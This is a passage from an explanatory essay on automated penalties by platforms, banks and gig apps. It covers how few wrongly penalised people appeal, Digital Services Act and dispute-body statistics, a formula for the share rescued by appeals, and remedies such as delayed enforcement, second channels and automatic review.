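In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in another dispute, over drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. It held that human involvement in the decision was little more than symbolic, so the drivers had a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

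### How many people appeal and how many win

The best figures come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In its first two years, users asked the platforms themselves to reconsider 165 million decisions about content or accounts. The platforms reversed almost 50 million (30 per cent), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Defenders of appeals can fairly say that no court could have corrected so many mistakes.

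People appeal only a small fraction of platforms' decisions. The Act's public database holds many billions of decisions, but a large share concern spam or shop listings that few people would contest.

Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But most of those cases came from people who wanted the platform to remove somebody else's post. For suspended accounts, the centre disagreed with the platform in 35 per cent of cases.

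Even that figure covers very few people. This is what happened to the requests about suspended accounts:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests to review a suspension | More than 14,000 |
| Requests the centre could accept | More than 5,000 |
| Suspensions it decided after seeing the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Suspensions it then found wrong | About 50 |

The centre usually could not examine the content because the platform had not sent it. When that happens, the centre makes a "default decision" in the user's favour. It made 7,378 of these across all types of dispute. These decisions count as wins for users, but platforms do not have to follow them, and nobody has examined whether the suspensions were justified.

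Winning a dispute may change little for the user. User Rights, another dispute body, based in Berlin, found 84.4 per cent of the platforms' decisions unjustified in the proceedings it concluded, though many of these were also cases with missing information. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that users got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7 per cent of cases against Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in a busy dispute system, but they have less reason to exaggerate how often it fails.

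Bank customers seem to complain even less. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, the industry's regulator. Two years later the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free, received about 3,900 complaints about closed accounts. If the number of closures stayed the same, that was roughly one complaint for every 90 closures. The ombudsman upheld 37 per cent of complaints of all kinds that year. Customers must first complain to the bank, which may take up to eight weeks to answer most complaints, long enough for rent to fall due.

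### Why a success rate says little about everyone else

A high success rate for appeals could mean that a company makes many mistakes, or only that people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes. If other platforms are similar, the 30 per cent of appealed decisions that platforms reverse is higher than the error rate for all their decisions.

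The success rate also does not show how many victims a company has missed. Suppose two companies each wrongly close 1,000 accounts, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly closed, and the owner appeals | 300 | 900 |
| Rightly closed, and the owner appeals | 200 | 600 |
| Appeals that succeed | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongly closed and never restored | 700 | 100 |

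Both companies would report the same success rate, but A leaves seven times as many innocent people locked out. A more useful measure is the share of wrongly penalised people who get their accounts back:

R = a × w × c

The share of wrongly penalised people whom appeals rescue is R = *a* × *w* × *c*, where *a* is the share who appeal, *w* is the share of those who win, and *c* is the share of wins that the company carries out. If three in ten appeal, eight in ten of those win and the company carries out half of the wins, R is 0.12, so the other 88 per cent get nothing. Companies and dispute bodies publish figures related to *w* and sometimes *c*. They cannot work out *a* from appeal records, because those records leave out wrongly penalised people who never appealed.

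For people who could not comply, *a* is probably low, because whatever caused the breach may also stop them from appealing. An enforcer who infers from a 1 per cent appeal rate that the other 99 per cent accept the penalty is mistaking silence for agreement, as Michigan did when its fraud software treated unanswered questionnaires as admissions of fraud.

### The Act's rule on complaints

The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision promptly if the complaint gives sufficient reason to think it was wrong. Article 20 also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

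The Act guarantees human involvement only in the handling of complaints. It allows software to close an account by itself, so people who cannot complain have no comparable guarantee. Platforms' systems already make half of all moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*.

It is also unclear how much the staff must do. Supervision could mean that a person reads every complaint, or that a manager checks a sample of the software's answers each week. If a manager only checks a sample, someone could lose an account and an appeal without anyone looking at either. A refusal in under a minute, such as Urbina's in the United States, would be hard to reconcile with a person reading every complaint. Meta has said that people will play a central part in the most critical decisions, including appeals against closed accounts. When Ströbele Romero asked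 Meta whether it guaranteed human oversight of every appeal, the company did not answer.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to give European users a text box for explaining an appeal and let them attach up to three files. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence and how much of that work software will do. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

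The new form should help people who can still reach it and have evidence. But people in some of the worst cases will still have nowhere else to appeal, because Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about child abuse material or hacked accounts, both of which were involved in Rodney's case.

The Act's complaint rules do not cover a frozen bank account, and they were not written for couriers. A separate EU law, the Platform Work Directive, goes further for gig workers by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The worker can demand a review of the decision and must get an answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

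### Why companies act first

Child safety is the companies' best reason for acting quickly. Each day of delay lets someone who is sharing pictures of child abuse share more, and perhaps go on abusing a child. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it. In 2021 the national clearing house for these reports alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, including Mark's and Cassio's sons. In Watkins's case, Google said there was "widespread demand" for the firmest action.

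Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021 for breaking its rules on child abuse material, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023). Interviewing every owner before disabling an account would take a large staff and warn the guilty ones. But if Google was wrong about 1 per cent of the accounts, it disabled more than 2,700 by mistake that year.

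Banks can defend freezes by pointing out that a stolen payment can pass through several accounts within minutes. Criminals stole about £1.17 billion through fraud in Britain in 2024, according to the trade body UK Finance. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. A bank may therefore lose its own money if it lets a bad payment through, but most of the harm from a wrongful freeze falls on the customer.

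These are good reasons to act quickly, but they support a much smaller penalty than the one Mark received. The threshold for benefit penalties, E / (E + F), makes this clearer. Here E is the harm of letting a guilty person go, and F is the harm of penalising an innocent one. Suppose letting an abuser keep sharing pictures is 19 times as bad as wrongly stopping a father from sharing for a week. The threshold is then 0.95, so the company should block sharing even if most of the people it flags are innocent.

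Once the company has blocked sharing, removed the pictures and told the police, letting the man read his old email does little further harm, but deleting an innocent family's photos is just as bad as before. If the deletion is four times as bad as letting a guilty man keep his email, the company should delete only when the chance that he is innocent is below 0.2, a lower threshold than before. It therefore needs to be much surer of his guilt before it deletes anything, and it has time to investigate.

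The argument about speed also does not apply to most gig work. A driver with a low rating endangers nobody by working for another two weeks. Lending an account to an unvetted stranger might endanger people, so Uber has a stronger reason to act quickly on a failed face check than Amazon does on a late parcel.

### Delay, a second channel and automatic review

A company can delay the penalty, give people another way to contact it, or look for its own mistakes without waiting for an appeal, and each of these remedies helps different people.

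Delaying enforcement works well where waiting is safe. Seattle requires delivery apps to give workers 14 days' notice before most dismissals. A similar rule in Phoenix would have let Normandin explain the locked gates while he was still earning. Under contracts made since April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice, with reasons, before closing an account. The rule has exceptions for suspected crime, so it does little for people whom a fraud filter has flagged. For them a short hold is better than a long freeze, and banks may now hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate. But delay doesn't help a person who never receives the notice, or who is still in hospital when the notice period ends.

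A second channel is a way to appeal that does not depend on what the person has lost. Google could have written to Mark by post, as the police did. A courier whose face the software rejects could show a passport to staff, and a bank could let a customer with no working phone go to a branch. This costs money, and thieves will use it too. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A second channel therefore needs staff who can check identity properly, which the chatbot evidently could not do. Such a channel also helps only people who know about the penalty and are well enough to contest it.

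Automatic review is the only one of these remedies that can help people who don't complain. The company would send some penalties to a trained reviewer without waiting for an appeal, starting with those most likely to be wrong. Signs of a mistake might include a first accusation after many years, a sign-in from a new country just before the offence, or an account closed only because it was linked to another. Amazon could check whether other drivers had failed to deliver to the same building. If several had, the gate was probably locked, and Amazon could restore all their ratings at once.

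Reviewers would still need more information than the software had. A second moderator looking at Mark's photos would probably have agreed with the first. In cases like his, the reviewer has to ask the person for an explanation through a channel that still works, and keep the data until they answer.

A company should also review a random sample of penalties that nobody appealed, because a search for warning signs finds only the kinds of mistakes the company already expects. If reviewers re-examined 1,000 of these penalties and found 100 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, give or take about two percentage points. The company could combine this rate with the number of successful appeals to estimate *a*, the share of wrongly penalised people who appeal. Defenders of fixed rules could reasonably rely on appeals if that share were nine in ten, but if it were one in ten,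 even a company with excellent reviewers could leave most of the people it wrongly penalised locked out.
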